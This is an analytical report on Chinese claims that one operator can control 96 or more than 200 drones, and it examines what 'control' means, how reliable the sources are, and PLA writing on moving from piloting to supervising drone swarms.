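# One operator, many drones: operator-to-swarm ratios in Chinese military writing

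## What does an operator-to-drone ratio measure?

Chinese state media, defence companies and military authors publish figures for how many drones one person can control. These figures are operator-to-swarm ratios. A ratio of 1:96 means that one person is said to control 96 drones. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, aired two such figures in early 2026. On 20 January, it reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026, in *PLA Watch*). On 25 March, CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) gave a figure of 96 for a system named Atlas. The Atlas launch vehicle bears the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned defence contractor.

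Nobody flies 96 aircraft by hand, so the meaning of the figure depends on what "control" involves and which people and drones the count includes.

A drone swarm (in Chinese *fengqun*, "bee swarm", or *jiqun*, "cluster") is a group of drones that coordinate through software and receive tasks as a group. A light show doesn't require a swarm, because each drone can follow a path written in advance without exchanging information with its neighbours. According to CCTV, the Atlas drones share information and adjust their positions in flight to hold formation and avoid collisions.

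*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports a stricter definition of a swarm from CETC's research institute: "an intelligent cluster combat system driven by collective emergence". Emergence here means group behaviour that arises from exchanges among the drones, without a central controller dictating each move. The institute warned against being impressed by the sight of "hundreds of drones flying together". Its proposed criteria for judging a swarm are survivability, situational awareness, planning and decision-making, mission execution, and learning, and do not include the number of drones per person.

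The operator is the person at the control console, not the commander who orders the mission or the crew who launch and maintain the drones. With a large group of drones, the operator mostly sets goals and limits, watches the drones, and steps in when needed, rather than steering them. This is called supervisory control, and an airline pilot does something similar after entering a route into the autopilot.

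An engagement is one attack on one target, whether by one drone or several. In engagement review, a person checks a particular target and decides whether to allow or stop the attack on it. There can be far fewer engagements than drones. In CCTV's March footage, the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on a test range and struck it, which was one engagement however many drones were flying. One operator with 96 drones has a ratio of 1:96 whether the drones attack one vehicle or 96, but an operator who reviews every engagement has one decision to make in the first case and 96 in the second.

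### Four meanings of "control"

In the most literal sense, operating a drone means steering it by hand, usually while watching the video from its camera. A pilot can fly a single small attack drone this way, but not dozens at once.

An operator can also assign each drone a task and leave the flying to its autopilot. One drone might photograph a bridge while another jams a radar and a third circles and waits. The operator's work still grows with the number of drones. If each order takes ten seconds, 96 orders take 16 minutes. An Atlas launcher carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so it is empty in under two and a half minutes. By then, the operator would have assigned tasks to about 14 of them.

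Giving the whole group one task removes that growth. The operator marks an area and a type of target, and software divides the work among the drones. The order takes no longer for 200 drones than for 20. CCTV's description of the NUDT test fits this meaning best. Morris and colleagues report that algorithms allocate the tasks and that the system shifts between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. A high ratio of this kind mainly reflects the capability of the software and the radio network, and is weak evidence of how much the operator can follow.

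Finally, "control" can mean watching with the power to stop. The operator might issue no orders after launch. This works only if the operator can see what is about to happen in time to stop it, and if the order to stop reaches the drone. The Atlas drones may not always receive that order. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes engineers in a Chinese state television video who claim that "even with zero signal" the drones can finish the mission together and operate "without human controls". If the engineers are right, a drone that has lost its radio link still counts towards the 96, although the operator cannot redirect it or call it off.

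One mission can mix these arrangements. An operator might give the group a task, watch its progress, and take over one drone by hand for the last few seconds. The only description in CCTV's English text is "a single operator controlling up to 96 drones", which fits several of these arrangements. In the same footage, an engineer, Zhang Wei, announces that the swarm "has autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that an autonomous strike will follow. This rules out steering, at least for the part of the mission shown.

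The broadcaster also likened the operator to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, a comparison that SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* repeats. Someone holding that string can pull all the kites together but cannot fly one separately. A television metaphor is thin evidence, but it too suggests that the operator gives orders to the group. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, wrote that the degree of autonomy the PLA's swarms have achieved "is not clear".

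### Which people, and which drones

It is also unclear what the "one" in these ratios counts. CCTV reports 96 drones per operator. SlashGear reports 96 per command vehicle, with two launch vehicles supplying 48 drones each. A command vehicle may hold several people, and a support vehicle handles logistics and maintenance. In the NUDT test, the 200 drones took off from multiple vehicles, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). The "1:200" ratio excludes the people who drove, loaded and maintained those vehicles.

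A hypothetical unit shows how much the ratio can vary depending on which people and drones are counted. The unit has ten people: an operator and three others in a command vehicle, two in each of two launch vehicles, and two in a support vehicle. It launches 80 drones during a mission, but no more than 50 are in the air at once because some strike their targets or crash before the last ones take off.

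| People counted | 80 drones launched | 50 drones in the air at once |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone (1) | 1:80 | 1:50 |
| Everyone in the command vehicle (4) | 1:20 | about 1:13 |
| Everyone in all four vehicles (10) | 1:8 | 1:5 |

All six ratios correctly describe the same mission. An army planning its manpower needs the bottom row, because it has to train, feed and protect all ten people. The right-hand column is a better measure of the load on the operator's attention, because a drone that has already hit something needs no more watching. State television's figures are the kind in the top row, which has the largest ratios.

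"Up to 96" may measure launch capacity rather than what an operator can do. Two launchers of 48 drones make exactly 96, so the figure could be the combined load of the launch vehicles that one command vehicle serves. A third launcher would then raise the ratio without any change in the operator's ability. CCTV's text does not mention any trial that gave operators more and more drones until they began to fail.

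The person at the console may also lack the authority to decide on a strike. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) notes that a Communist Party committee oversees major decisions in a PLA unit, and that the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, the party's officer in the unit. The ratio leaves these people out, even when the operator has to wait for their decision.

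### In, on and outside the loop

Chinese military authors have their own terms for three positions a person can hold relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting.

With the human in the loop (*ren zai huan zhong*), a person controls the drone remotely throughout. With the human on the loop (*ren zai huan shang*), the drone acts on preset instructions and a person intervenes when necessary. With the human outside the loop (*ren zai huan wai*), the drone interprets the commander's intention and carries out the task by itself.

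The same phrases have different meanings in English-language debate about weapons, where "human in the loop" usually means that the weapon cannot attack until a person approves, though it may do everything else alone. Most English-speaking writers would say a human is in the loop if a drone flies itself to an area, finds a tank and then waits for approval to attack. The Chinese scheme reserves "in the loop" for drones that a person controls remotely throughout, so the nearest fit for this drone is "on the loop".

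The Chinese term "in the loop" is therefore narrower, and "on the loop" is correspondingly wider. "On the loop" covers both a drone that waits for permission to attack and one that attacks unless somebody objects. The difference matters for engagement review because, if the operator is busy or asleep, the first drone does not attack and the second does. A Chinese author who writes that people are moving from "in" to "on" the loop may mean only that autopilots have replaced joysticks, or may mean that nobody approves individual attacks any more.

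English writers tend to use "out of the loop" for a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no possibility of human intervention. Under the Chinese definition of "outside the loop", the machine works out what the commander's intention requires. A person still starts the process but does not specify the steps.

A ratio of 1:96 rules out "in the loop" in the Chinese sense, since one person cannot remotely control 96 aircraft throughout a mission. It is compatible with either of the other two positions in this scheme.

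### How much authority each kind of Chinese source has

Chinese writing on drones ranges from textbooks for generals to company publicity, and a statement about human control carries more authority in some of these sources than in others. Authority here means how close a source is to what the PLA's leadership has decided. It is separate from technical reliability, so an engineering paper can be a better guide to what a machine does than any strategy textbook.

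The most authoritative public sources are the *Science of Military Strategy* and the government's white papers on defence. The PLA's National Defense University publishes the current series of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers, and revised it in August 2020. Joel Wuthnow, a PLA specialist at the US National Defense University, compared that revision with the 2017 edition in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. He calls the volumes "doctrinal teaching materials" rather than doctrine itself. They carry weight because a lieutenant general led the drafting team, the drafters probably had access to classified documents, and the university trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel upwards.

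The next source is *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Officers and scholars use it to develop ideas that may later enter the textbooks. Their articles show what serious people in the institution are considering, but they do not bind any unit.

PLA Daily is harder to classify because many of its articles are signed commentaries that argue a case. Foreign readers are tempted to treat them all as policy because the paper is, according to USC Libraries' *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily)*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. DroneXL, drawing on the South China Morning Post, counted at least four commentaries between 30 July and late November 2026 in favour of giving frontline commanders more freedom to act. One proposed that a frontline unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat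 and narrow again afterwards, while larger operations stayed under central command, which suggests that the army did not already work this way. The series is good evidence that there is a debate and that the leadership is willing to let it be published.

Technical papers, many from NUDT and other military institutes, are weaker guides to policy. They describe algorithms, simulations and sometimes flight tests, so they are useful for details of what a swarm can do and under which conditions.

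State television and company statements rank last as evidence, because broadcasters want striking pictures and manufacturers want orders. The 2026 ratios reached the public through these sources. In the article that Liang reported in September 2026, CETC's own institute complained of redundant projects in the swarm industry and of an "excessive focus on hype over tangible results".

The most authoritative Chinese texts do little to make up for this. Chen and Stewart concluded in April 2025 that they contain plenty of praise for unmanned warfare but almost nothing on autonomy (how much a machine may decide) or command (who directs it). Wuthnow's comparison is consistent with this, since it mentions no new passage in the 2020 textbook on how much a machine may decide. The textbook does have new passages on "intelligentization", the PLA's word for bringing artificial intelligence, robotics and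 related technology into warfare. Most of its chapters on the individual services treat this as a requirement for future forces, and another addition, in the chapter on war planning, describes the rapid spread of such technology as a feature of present-day wars.

In November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a newer white paper, on arms control. Its section on military AI mentions drone swarms among the new features of recent wars and calls for ensuring that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". It does not specify whether a person must steer the weapon, assign its tasks or merely be able to stop it, and it does not explain how anyone should command a swarm.

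Part of the explanation may be that these texts are about strategy, and rules for individual operators would more naturally appear in the PLA's texts on campaigns and tactics. China Brief described the core texts at those levels as quite old; the last edition of the *Science of Campaigns* dated from 2006. The PLA may also keep its rules for swarm operators secret, or it may not have settled them yet.

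## What ratios have Chinese sources claimed, and on what evidence?

Of the Chinese swarm tests and exhibits in the table below, only the two that CCTV broadcast in early 2026 have a reported number of operators. The earlier announcements gave the number of drones but not the number of operators.

| Date | Who made the claim | Drones | Operators | Shown or described | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
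| November 2016 | CETC | 67 | Not given | Formation take-off, joint search, mass attack | Who controlled the flight |
| June 2017 | CETC | 119 | Not given | Catapult launches, gathering in the air, encirclement | Who controlled the flight |
| 2017 or 2018 | CETC | 200 | Not given | A record launch | Who controlled the flight |
| 2020 | Not named | Not given | Not given | Land-and-air test with strikes on ground targets | The size of the swarm and the crew |
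| January 2026 | CCTV, on NUDT's test | More than 200 | 1 | Researchers watching several drones on a screen | How many drones flew, and whether any hit a target |
| March 2026 | CCTV, on CETC's Atlas | 96 | 1 | Launches, an operator at work, one target hit | How many drones flew at once, and who else was working |
| December 2026 | CCTV's website, from the Zhuhai air show | 16 per vehicle | Not given | Two vehicles on display | How many people control the drones |

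### Before 2026

The older norm was at least one person per drone. In *有人/无人机智能协同*, Lv, Ran and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on teamwork between crewed aircraft and drones. They wrote that drones were mainly controlled by operators in ground stations, and that some still needed two or more people to manage the aircraft and its payload. Two of the four authors worked at a CETC research academy, so this account comes partly from within the company behind Atlas. They also judged Chinese research on human-machine cooperation to be at an early stage, with shallow theory and few applications.

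Two people per drone and 96 drones per person are ratios for different jobs, so the change from one to the other doesn't measure improvement at a single job. The crews that Lv and colleagues had in mind fly one aircraft and operate its cameras or weapons, while software flies the drones in Atlas.

In its early flights, CETC was mainly trying to fly larger swarms. *无人集群试验评估现状及技术方法综述* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a review of how engineers test unmanned swarms, lists flights of 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones under the years 2016 to 2017. *中國大陸無人機「集群作戰」發展之研究*, written by two Taiwanese officers, 陳 and 徐 (2021), in Taiwan's air force journal, explains that fixed-wing drones are harder to fly in a group than quadcopters because they cannot stop and hover. Each drone has to keep measuring where its neighbours are and correcting its course as it moves. The article also describes what the first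 two flights involved.

CETC announced the 67-drone flight at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016. According to the officers, the drones took off in formation, formed a radio network with no central node, avoided one another and searched a wide area together. They also practised a saturation attack, using more weapons than a target's defences can handle at once. In June 2017, 119 drones took off from catapults in quick succession, gathered in the air, split into groups for several targets and carried out an encirclement.

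The date of the 200-drone flight is less certain. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported it on 16 May as a national record for fixed-wing swarms, but the year is unclear. 2018 is more likely than 2017, despite the heading in Zhao and colleagues' list, because a flight of 119 drones in June 2017 would hardly have been worth announcing a month after a flight of 200.

Neither that list nor the Taiwanese article gives the number of operators for any of these flights. The competition at the time was over the number of aircraft. Zhao and colleagues cite a January 2017 Defense News report on a Pentagon swarm of 103 drones, a number CETC exceeded five months later. They also list a 2018 exercise with 56 unmanned boats as the largest in the world, but don't say how many people ran it.

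CETC may have needed few operators for the 119-drone flight, despite the missing figure. 陳 and 徐, drawing on a Taiwanese newspaper report about the flight, write that drones in such a group communicate, adjust to their surroundings and need a person only to assign the task. If that was already true in 2017, CETC could have advertised a ratio of 1:119 then. The change by 2026 may partly reflect what publicists chose to count.

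Some later tests attempted more with fewer drones. Zhao and colleagues list a 2018 flight of only 20 drones, which planned their mission and pooled their sensor data. Another test that year used methods based on how wolves hunt to divide targets among the drones and to track and surround those targets. A 2020 test used a fixed-wing swarm that combined land and air units, and included reconnaissance, attacks on ground targets and precision strikes. *China's Shahed-Like Drones Point To A Potentially Alarming New Scale* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video that probably shows this test, in which some drones launch from a block of tubes on a light military vehicle and others from helicopters. Zhao and colleagues give neither the number of drones nor the number of operators for the 2020 test.

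The new element in the January 2026 broadcast was the claim that one person was enough to operate the swarm. The truck-mounted launcher predated the broadcast, and the same list includes a swarm of folding-wing drones launched from boxes as early as 2016. CETC had also announced a flight of 200 fixed-wing drones about eight years before the broadcast.

### January 2026: more than 200 drones

CCTV reported on the NUDT test in a defence news programme on Tuesday 20 January. Much of the English coverage comes from one article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Indian broadcaster NDTV and Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) carried the same syndicated summary of that article, so they don't independently confirm its claims.

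The summary refers to "a single soldier", but the CCTV sentence it quotes refers to "a single person". It describes footage of researchers watching the live status of multiple drones on a screen, and does not suggest that a soldier from an ordinary unit sat at the console. It mentions neither footage of 200 drones in the air nor a strike on a target.

CCTV also describes an ability, stating that one person "can control" more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from multiple vehicles. One person may have done this during the test, but the wording would also fit a system whose designers had only calculated the figure or reached it in simulation. On 23 January, within three days of CCTV's report, DroneXL turned this into a claim about a filmed event, writing that the PLA had broadcast footage of a single operator directing 200 drones.

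CCTV said the swarm gained its abilities through extensive training on simulators and in real flights. The drones came from a vehicle called Swarm I. Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT's school of intelligent science, told CCTV that the drones negotiate with one another using the algorithm each one carries.

Xiang also provided the only evidence in either broadcast of testing under hostile conditions. The team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference, and Xiang said that drones with this algorithm could still plan their own routes and search an area. The quoted remarks do not include the strength of the interference or the number of drones that flew through it. The reports also do not connect this trial to the claim about one person, so the broadcast is not evidence that someone controlled 200 drones under jamming.

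### March 2026: Atlas and its 96 drones

The March broadcast is better documented. CCTV+, CCTV's video agency, distributed it to foreign broadcasters as *China's drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026), with an English script and a shot list. 环球网, the Global Times's Chinese-language site, carried the Chinese text from CCTV's military channel as *首次全流程展示!国产无人机蜂群作战系统震撼亮相* (2026). The Chinese title describes the broadcast as the first demonstration of the "full process", from finding a target to hitting it.

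The agency's clip lasts 79 seconds. According to the shot list, it begins with a Swarm-2 vehicle launching drones and an operator at work. Screens then show the test range and the swarm. The engineer Zhang Wei describes one drone's approach as seen from its own camera, and a drone hits the target. After more shots of drones in flight, the clip ends with an animation.

The clip shows the vehicle launching drones, a person sitting at a console and a drone hitting something on a range. The number 96 comes only from the narration. The shot list gives no count of the drones in the air, and the last images of the swarm are computer graphics.

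The 79-second clip is also too short to show 96 launches at the rate CCTV reported. At one launch every three seconds, a vehicle filmed continuously would release 27 drones, and two filmed together would release 54. A wide shot could still have captured the whole formation in the air, but the list describes those shots only as "drones flying".

The narration is also vague about the day's flying, and neither the Chinese text nor the English script states that 96 drones flew at once on that range. The Chinese text says that nearly 100 fast drones have to form up closely during a mission and allow for air currents without colliding. The English script says that nearly 100 drones "can" do this.

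The two versions also differ on the ratio. The Chinese text omits the English script's "up to" and says that a single "technician" (*jishu renyuan*) can "easily" control 96 drones. "Technician" implies specialist training, but it could describe either an employee of the institute that built the system or a member of the armed forces. A demonstration by the software's developers would be weaker evidence of what an army can do than one by soldiers trained to use it.

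The comparison with kites on a string appears in the Chinese text but not in the English script. The Chinese verb, *qian*, means to hold or lead something by a line, as one leads an ox. The version that reached English-speaking readers, "flying 100 kites", therefore suggests more skill than the original does. The image also conflicts with an earlier line in the same text, which describes drones that, unlike kites, each have a "smart brain" and exchange information.

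In both texts, Atlas carries out reconnaissance and identifies the command vehicle before the launcher opens and the attacking drones take off, so something must already have been observing the targets. Zhang credits the identification to "our drone swarm", so the likeliest explanation is that scouting drones had gone up earlier and the attackers followed in a second wave. CCTV says the system can be used this way, with either scouts or jamming drones going ahead of the attackers, but does not give the size of either wave. A dozen drones would have been enough for everything on the shot list.

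In the Chinese text, the drones hit the target on the first attempt, and Zhang's commentary describes a single drone locking on and closing in. Any other drones in the air at that moment may have been circling, scouting or waiting for their turn.

The setting was easy for the attackers. Neither text mentions jamming by an opponent, defensive fire, decoys beyond the two extra targets, or moving targets. Air currents are the only difficulty CCTV mentions.

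### What the vehicles imply

Atlas's 96 drones fill two Swarm-2 launchers, at 48 drones each. The Swarm-2 first appeared in public at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm* reports that the vehicle in the January test also carries 48 drones. Four of those vehicles would carry 192 drones, so the "more than 200" claimed in January would require at least five, which could carry up to 240.

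Unlike the Atlas figure, the January figure doesn't match a set of full launchers, because no whole number of full vehicles gives a total just above 200. Either some launchers were partly empty, CCTV rounded the number down, or the figure comes from a simulation or a software limit rather than the vehicles on hand.

The later broadcast has the lower ratio, which is also odd. If one person could control more than 200 drones in January, Chinese engineers can't believe that the March figure of 96 is the limit. The two systems may have different software, since NUDT ran the first test and CETC's name is on the second system. Or the difference may only reflect how many launchers each plan included.

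Two Atlas launchers launching at the same time would put 96 drones in the air in two minutes and 21 seconds, the time one launcher takes to empty. If they launched one after the other, they would need about four and three-quarter minutes.

The reports give no launch interval for January. If Swarm I also releases a drone every three seconds, five vehicles with 40 drones each would take just under two minutes to launch all 200. "Launched simultaneously" could then only mean that the vehicles were launching at the same time. A drone would join the swarm every 0.6 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to check each one as it arrives.

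The arithmetic also gives the minimum equipment that the "one" in each ratio needs. Atlas needs at least four vehicles for a swarm of 96, including its command and support vehicles. A swarm of more than 200 needs five launchers, not counting command or maintenance vehicles. Neither broadcast gives the number of people in these vehicles.

### Claims since March

Later reports mostly repeated the March figure or changed what it referred to. By 27 March, the EurAsian Times (2026) was reporting that a single command vehicle, rather than a single person, controlled 96 drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute repeated the one-person version in September and attributed it to CETC. It found the claim somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies had also made bold claims about autonomous control and swarming. That is a weak reason, since those companies also sell drones and their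 advertising can't confirm CETC's. Liang described the vehicles in the Atlas demonstration that same month, in an article based on CETC's own survey of the field, but did not give the ratio.

Several exhibits at the Zhuhai air show, which opened on 7 December 2026, involved swarms, but the reports on them give no operator-to-drone ratio. A report on CCTV's website, *“肚子里”藏16架无人机！珠海航展这台无人战车威力太强* (央视网, 2026), presented two unmanned all-terrain vehicles that each hold 16 small attack drones with anti-armour warheads. It called the combination a vehicle with its own swarm and described it as remotely operated. That could mean that one person controls all 16 drones, or that each drone has its own operator, with the operators taking turns at a screen.

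Newdick covered two jet-powered attack drones at the show, the CS-200 and CS-500, from a subsidiary of the state aircraft maker AVIC. The company plans to build 10,000 a year at first and has mentioned an eventual capacity of 100,000. The Global Times wrote that the drones could attack in coordinated swarms. Newdick replied that neither the exhibition, which displayed a dozen CS-200s, nor the reporting demonstrated successful autonomous swarm operations. Newdick also pointed out that coordinating many aircraft under jamming is much harder than following a preset route by satellite navigation, which is mature technology.

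*Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026), published before the show opened, reports that the first version of a control system called Hongshan appeared in 2024 with demonstrations of coordinated drone flights. The new version links drones with ground vehicles and boats, which would make any future ratio harder to interpret. A ratio of 1:50, for example, might count a patrol boat and a hand-sized quadcopter as one machine each.

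Some commentary in Chinese state media before the show was much more cautious than CCTV, which had said in March that one person could easily control 96 drones. In December, the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) carried a Global Times column, *中国先进无人机扎堆亮相珠海，美国空军：我们面临一个大问题* (2026), which predicted that drones would have only limited autonomy for a long time. It praised the Chinese air force for making the second crew member in two-seat fighters such as the J-20S the drone operator, and it attributed American plans for a lone fighter pilot to direct as many as eight drones to inflated hopes for the technology. The column doesn't directly contradict the Atlas claim, because it concerns large combat drones in a fast air battle, and the American pilot would also have a fighter to fly.

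### How far to trust the figures

The sizes of the early flights are the best supported of these numbers. Zhao and colleagues included them in a technical review, and the Taiwanese officers, who had no wish to flatter CETC, accepted the first two. However, neither group counted the drones itself, and the figures originate with CETC. The officers were also arguing that Taiwan should build its own swarms, so a strong opponent suited their case.

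Footage from the state broadcaster CCTV supports the claims about Atlas's launcher and its strike on a target that appears stationary. Because CCTV selected and edited the shots, they are good evidence that the system can do these things but poor evidence of how often it fails. CCTV mentions no misses, crashes or abandoned attempts.

Both ratios, 1:96 and more than 200 drones per operator, come from CCTV's narration. In the remarks that the reports quote, the two named specialists, Xiang and Zhang, describe what the drones do for themselves but give neither figure. CETC or NUDT presumably supplied the numbers, but no named engineer vouches for them in these accounts or explains how they were reached. The 1:96 ratio is slightly better supported because the original Chinese sentence is available, the number fits the known equipment and the film includes an operator. The claim of more than 200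 depends on a translated sentence and a shot of several people at a screen.

A test of the ratio would have to include problems, such as drones dropping out, a wrong target or a change of orders, and record how the operator responded. A longer film of a smooth demonstration would add little evidence, because the operator may have almost nothing to do when the software works as planned, and the film would look the same whether they were following all 96 drones or none.

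Chinese engineers already have measures they could use in such a trial. Zhao and colleagues complain that swarm testing has unclear measures and vague standards, but those they collect from earlier studies include the numbers of participating personnel, mission drones, relay drones, command vehicles and ground data terminals. Others cover the average time needed to deal with a fault, the share of drones that survive and the share of targets destroyed. Zhao and colleagues also describe data envelopment analysis, a method for ranking systems by how much they achieve with the people and equipment they use, which researchers have applied to the make-up of drone units. CCTV reported none of these measurements for either swarm.

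## How do Chinese military authors describe the change from piloting to supervising?

Chinese military authors have expected for about a decade that people will stop steering drones one by one and supervise groups of them instead. The Jamestown Foundation's 2017 study *Swarms at War* found that PLA strategists expected swarms to be semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. Chinese authors disagree about how much the supervisor should leave to the machines.

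The main positions appear in five works published between 2018 and 2023, by Li Jiafu; Zhang Yuantao and co-authors; Chen Yugong; Guo Yilun and Ma Quan; and Hua Ji. English readers know these works largely through summaries, which convey their categories more clearly than the reasoning behind them.

### Command by intervention

In a 2018 article in *China Military Science*, Li sorts drone operations by whether a person is in, on or outside the loop, and treats autonomous swarms as the main mode of the future. Li also describes command by intervention, in which unmanned systems operate on their own and a human commander steps in at chosen points.

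Suppose a commander sends a swarm to destroy an air-defence battery and chooses three such points: when the drones reach the search area, when they report finding the battery, and when they have lost a third of their number. Software runs the mission in between, so the commander has three decisions to make whether the swarm has 20 drones or 200.

Command by intervention therefore suits high ratios, but it also makes them less informative. The commander's workload depends on the number of intervention points and the time between them. A commander can study an image of the target if decisions come two minutes apart, but not if they come two seconds apart. It also matters when the points occur. Li held that strikes need human intervention, which puts at least one point before an attack, but another commander could use the same method and step in only during the search.

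Engineers were working on a similar idea before Li wrote. *有人/无人机协同作战* (Zhang Honghong, Li Wenhua and colleagues, 2024), a review of combat by crewed aircraft and drones together, cites a 2015 paper by Chen Jun and colleagues on "limited intervention" in the decisions of such teams. It also cites a 2018 paper that approached intervention through human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Both papers concern drones that accompany a crewed aircraft, so their results may not hold for one person at a console with 96 drones.

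A writer in PLA Daily (2023) described more exactly what the person hands over. The person sets the task's starting state, its intended end state, and limits on what happens in between. The drones then keep formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from the crewed platform with "relative autonomy". For the air-defence battery, the end state might be a radar that no longer transmits, and the limits might include a boundary that no drone may cross.

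Under this arrangement, the supervisor does much of the work before the drones take off. A pilot who sees a school beside the target can turn away, but a supervisor who isn't watching that drone must have anticipated the school and written a limit that covers it.

### Stages of autonomy

Hua Ji's 2023 scheme has three stages: people operate the machines, people and machines coordinate, and the machines operate autonomously. This order suggests that the human steadily withdraws, though other Chinese schemes show a less orderly progression.

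Lv and colleagues sort teams of crewed aircraft and drones by how autonomous the drones are. In a fully centralised team, the drones support the crewed aircraft. In a partly centralised one, the people in the aircraft help the drones make decisions. In a team with no centre, the drones decide for themselves and work with the crewed aircraft as equals, each side making up for the other's weaknesses. Lv and colleagues present these as ways to organise a team and give no timetable for moving from one to the next.

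Zhang Honghong and colleagues have five levels, which rate the drones' abilities and the crewed aircraft's role separately.

| Level | What the drones can do | What the crewed aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a fully structured control plan | Exchanges data with the drones through a ground station |
| 2 | Diagnose faults and reconfigure themselves | Receives the drones' data directly |
| 3 | Make decisions and replan as the task changes | Controls the drones' payload, such as sensors |
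| 4 | Coordinate with other drones and systems | Controls the drones' flight |
| 5 | Learn, and organise themselves as a swarm | Controls launch and recovery |

The drones become more independent at each level, as in Hua's scheme, but the crewed aircraft also gains more control over them. The right-hand column closely follows STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets one force's control station work with another's drones. Zhang Honghong and colleagues cite an introduction to the standard. Each NATO level adds a kind of control to those available at the levels below. If the Chinese levels work the same way, the crew at level 5 can do everything in the column, including flying the drones.

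A swarm at the top of this scale could therefore be highly autonomous and still fully controllable by a human. Hua's last stage may look similar from the outside, but its name doesn't show whether a person can take over.

Autonomy can also change during a flight. Lv and colleagues describe a 2020 design by Roth, Schulte and colleagues with a pilot, who handles the crewed aircraft's navigation and communications, and a commander, who plans the mission for the aircraft and the drones. A software assistant does more when they are busy and less when they have time to spare. A ratio measured while the assistant is doing most of the work would be too high for periods when it hands tasks back.

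### What the slogan implies for numbers of people

A slogan in Chinese military writing describes the change as a move from humans supported by unmanned systems to unmanned systems supported by humans. In the first arrangement, a drone scouts ahead for a fighter pilot, who makes the attack. In the second, drones make the attack, and people plan, supply and supervise it.

Iida (2020) found the same expectation in a survey of PLA writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*. The PLA writers expected drones to do most of the fighting at the front, while people withdrew to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns, which are large operations made up of many battles. Commanders and AI would make decisions together, each complementing the other.

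The slogan is about roles and doesn't fix a ratio. Two people in a fighter with four accompanying drones have the same 1:2 ratio as twenty people on the ground who plan for, launch and repair 40 drones, although the two groups have opposite roles in the slogan. The change would mainly reduce how many people an army needs within range of the enemy, not necessarily how many it needs overall.

The benefits that Chinese authors claim for drones fit this reading because they don't require one person to control a hundred drones. Ditter (2025) reports in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study for CNA of Chinese writing from about 2019 to 2024, that these authors expect fewer casualties, because fewer soldiers have to go on the most dangerous missions, and expect drone operators to be easier to train.

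Chen Yugong's 2020 scheme divides the work between manned and unmanned elements. Lv and colleagues explain why engineers would want this. Drones assess a situation precisely and consistently, but they understand little of it and adapt badly to new surroundings. People understand and adapt better, but they are less precise, differ from one another, and get tired. By this reasoning, people should keep the tasks that need understanding, even when drones greatly outnumber them.

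Several sources suggest that the reversal is some way off. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) found that Chinese authors still expected drones to support crewed fighters in advanced air combat for the foreseeable future, which is the first half of the slogan. Specialists from the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in a 2024 article cited by Ditter that uncrewed equipment was not ready to replace most soldiers. PLA authors can predict that humans will support machines, but it would be politically unwise for them to suggest that humans will matter less. Pollpeter and Loomis (2022), in *China AI and Autonomy Report*, cite a Chinese article according to which Xi Jinping had determined that humans, not machines, are decisive.

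### How much to delegate

Guo Yilun and Ma Quan are the most cautious of the five about delegation. In their 2022 account, manned platforms control the swarms and delegate little to them. In Li's account, by contrast, a swarm outside the loop acts on the commander's intention.

The more a commander delegates to a swarm, the less specific the orders could be. For example, a commander might want to keep enemy aircraft on the ground until dawn. With little delegation, people would turn that goal into tasks, such as cratering a runway at two points, and assign them to groups of drones. If the swarm acts on intention, it would receive only the goal, and its software would choose whether to attack the runway, the fuel store or the control tower. One person might direct either kind of swarm.

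Chinese engineers have modelled something close to the cautious version. Lv and colleagues describe a 2020 model of an air-to-air mission in which a headquarters plans the mission and a ground station prepares the drones' tasks before take-off. In the combat area, the crewed aircraft takes control of the drones for the search and the attack. Because three groups of people direct the same drones at different times, a ratio with a single "operator" describes at most one phase of the mission.

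Lv and colleagues also wrote that drone control would inevitably move from ground stations into aircraft, because remote control from the ground could not keep up with a changing battle. CETC, whose research academy employed two of these authors, later built Atlas with its command vehicle on the ground. Atlas doesn't refute the prediction, which concerned drones that fly with crewed aircraft, but it shows that the Chinese literature on crewed aircraft and drones is an imperfect guide to truck-launched swarms.

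Authors who want more delegation usually cite speed as the reason. A writer in PLA Daily (2021) listed how long forces took to observe, orient, decide and act in successive wars: about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones that both found and struck targets nearly eliminated the delay. The writer concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow".

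These figures support delegation less than they seem to. Between 1991 and 2003 the cycle shortened by a factor of more than 400 while people continued to approve strikes. The last reduction came from putting the camera and the weapon on the same aircraft, and remote crews flew the Turkish-made armed drones that Azerbaijan used in that war. Better equipment evidently removed most of the delay while keeping a person involved. The argument is stronger for swarms, where many decisions may be needed at once, but the wars on the list aren't a test of that.

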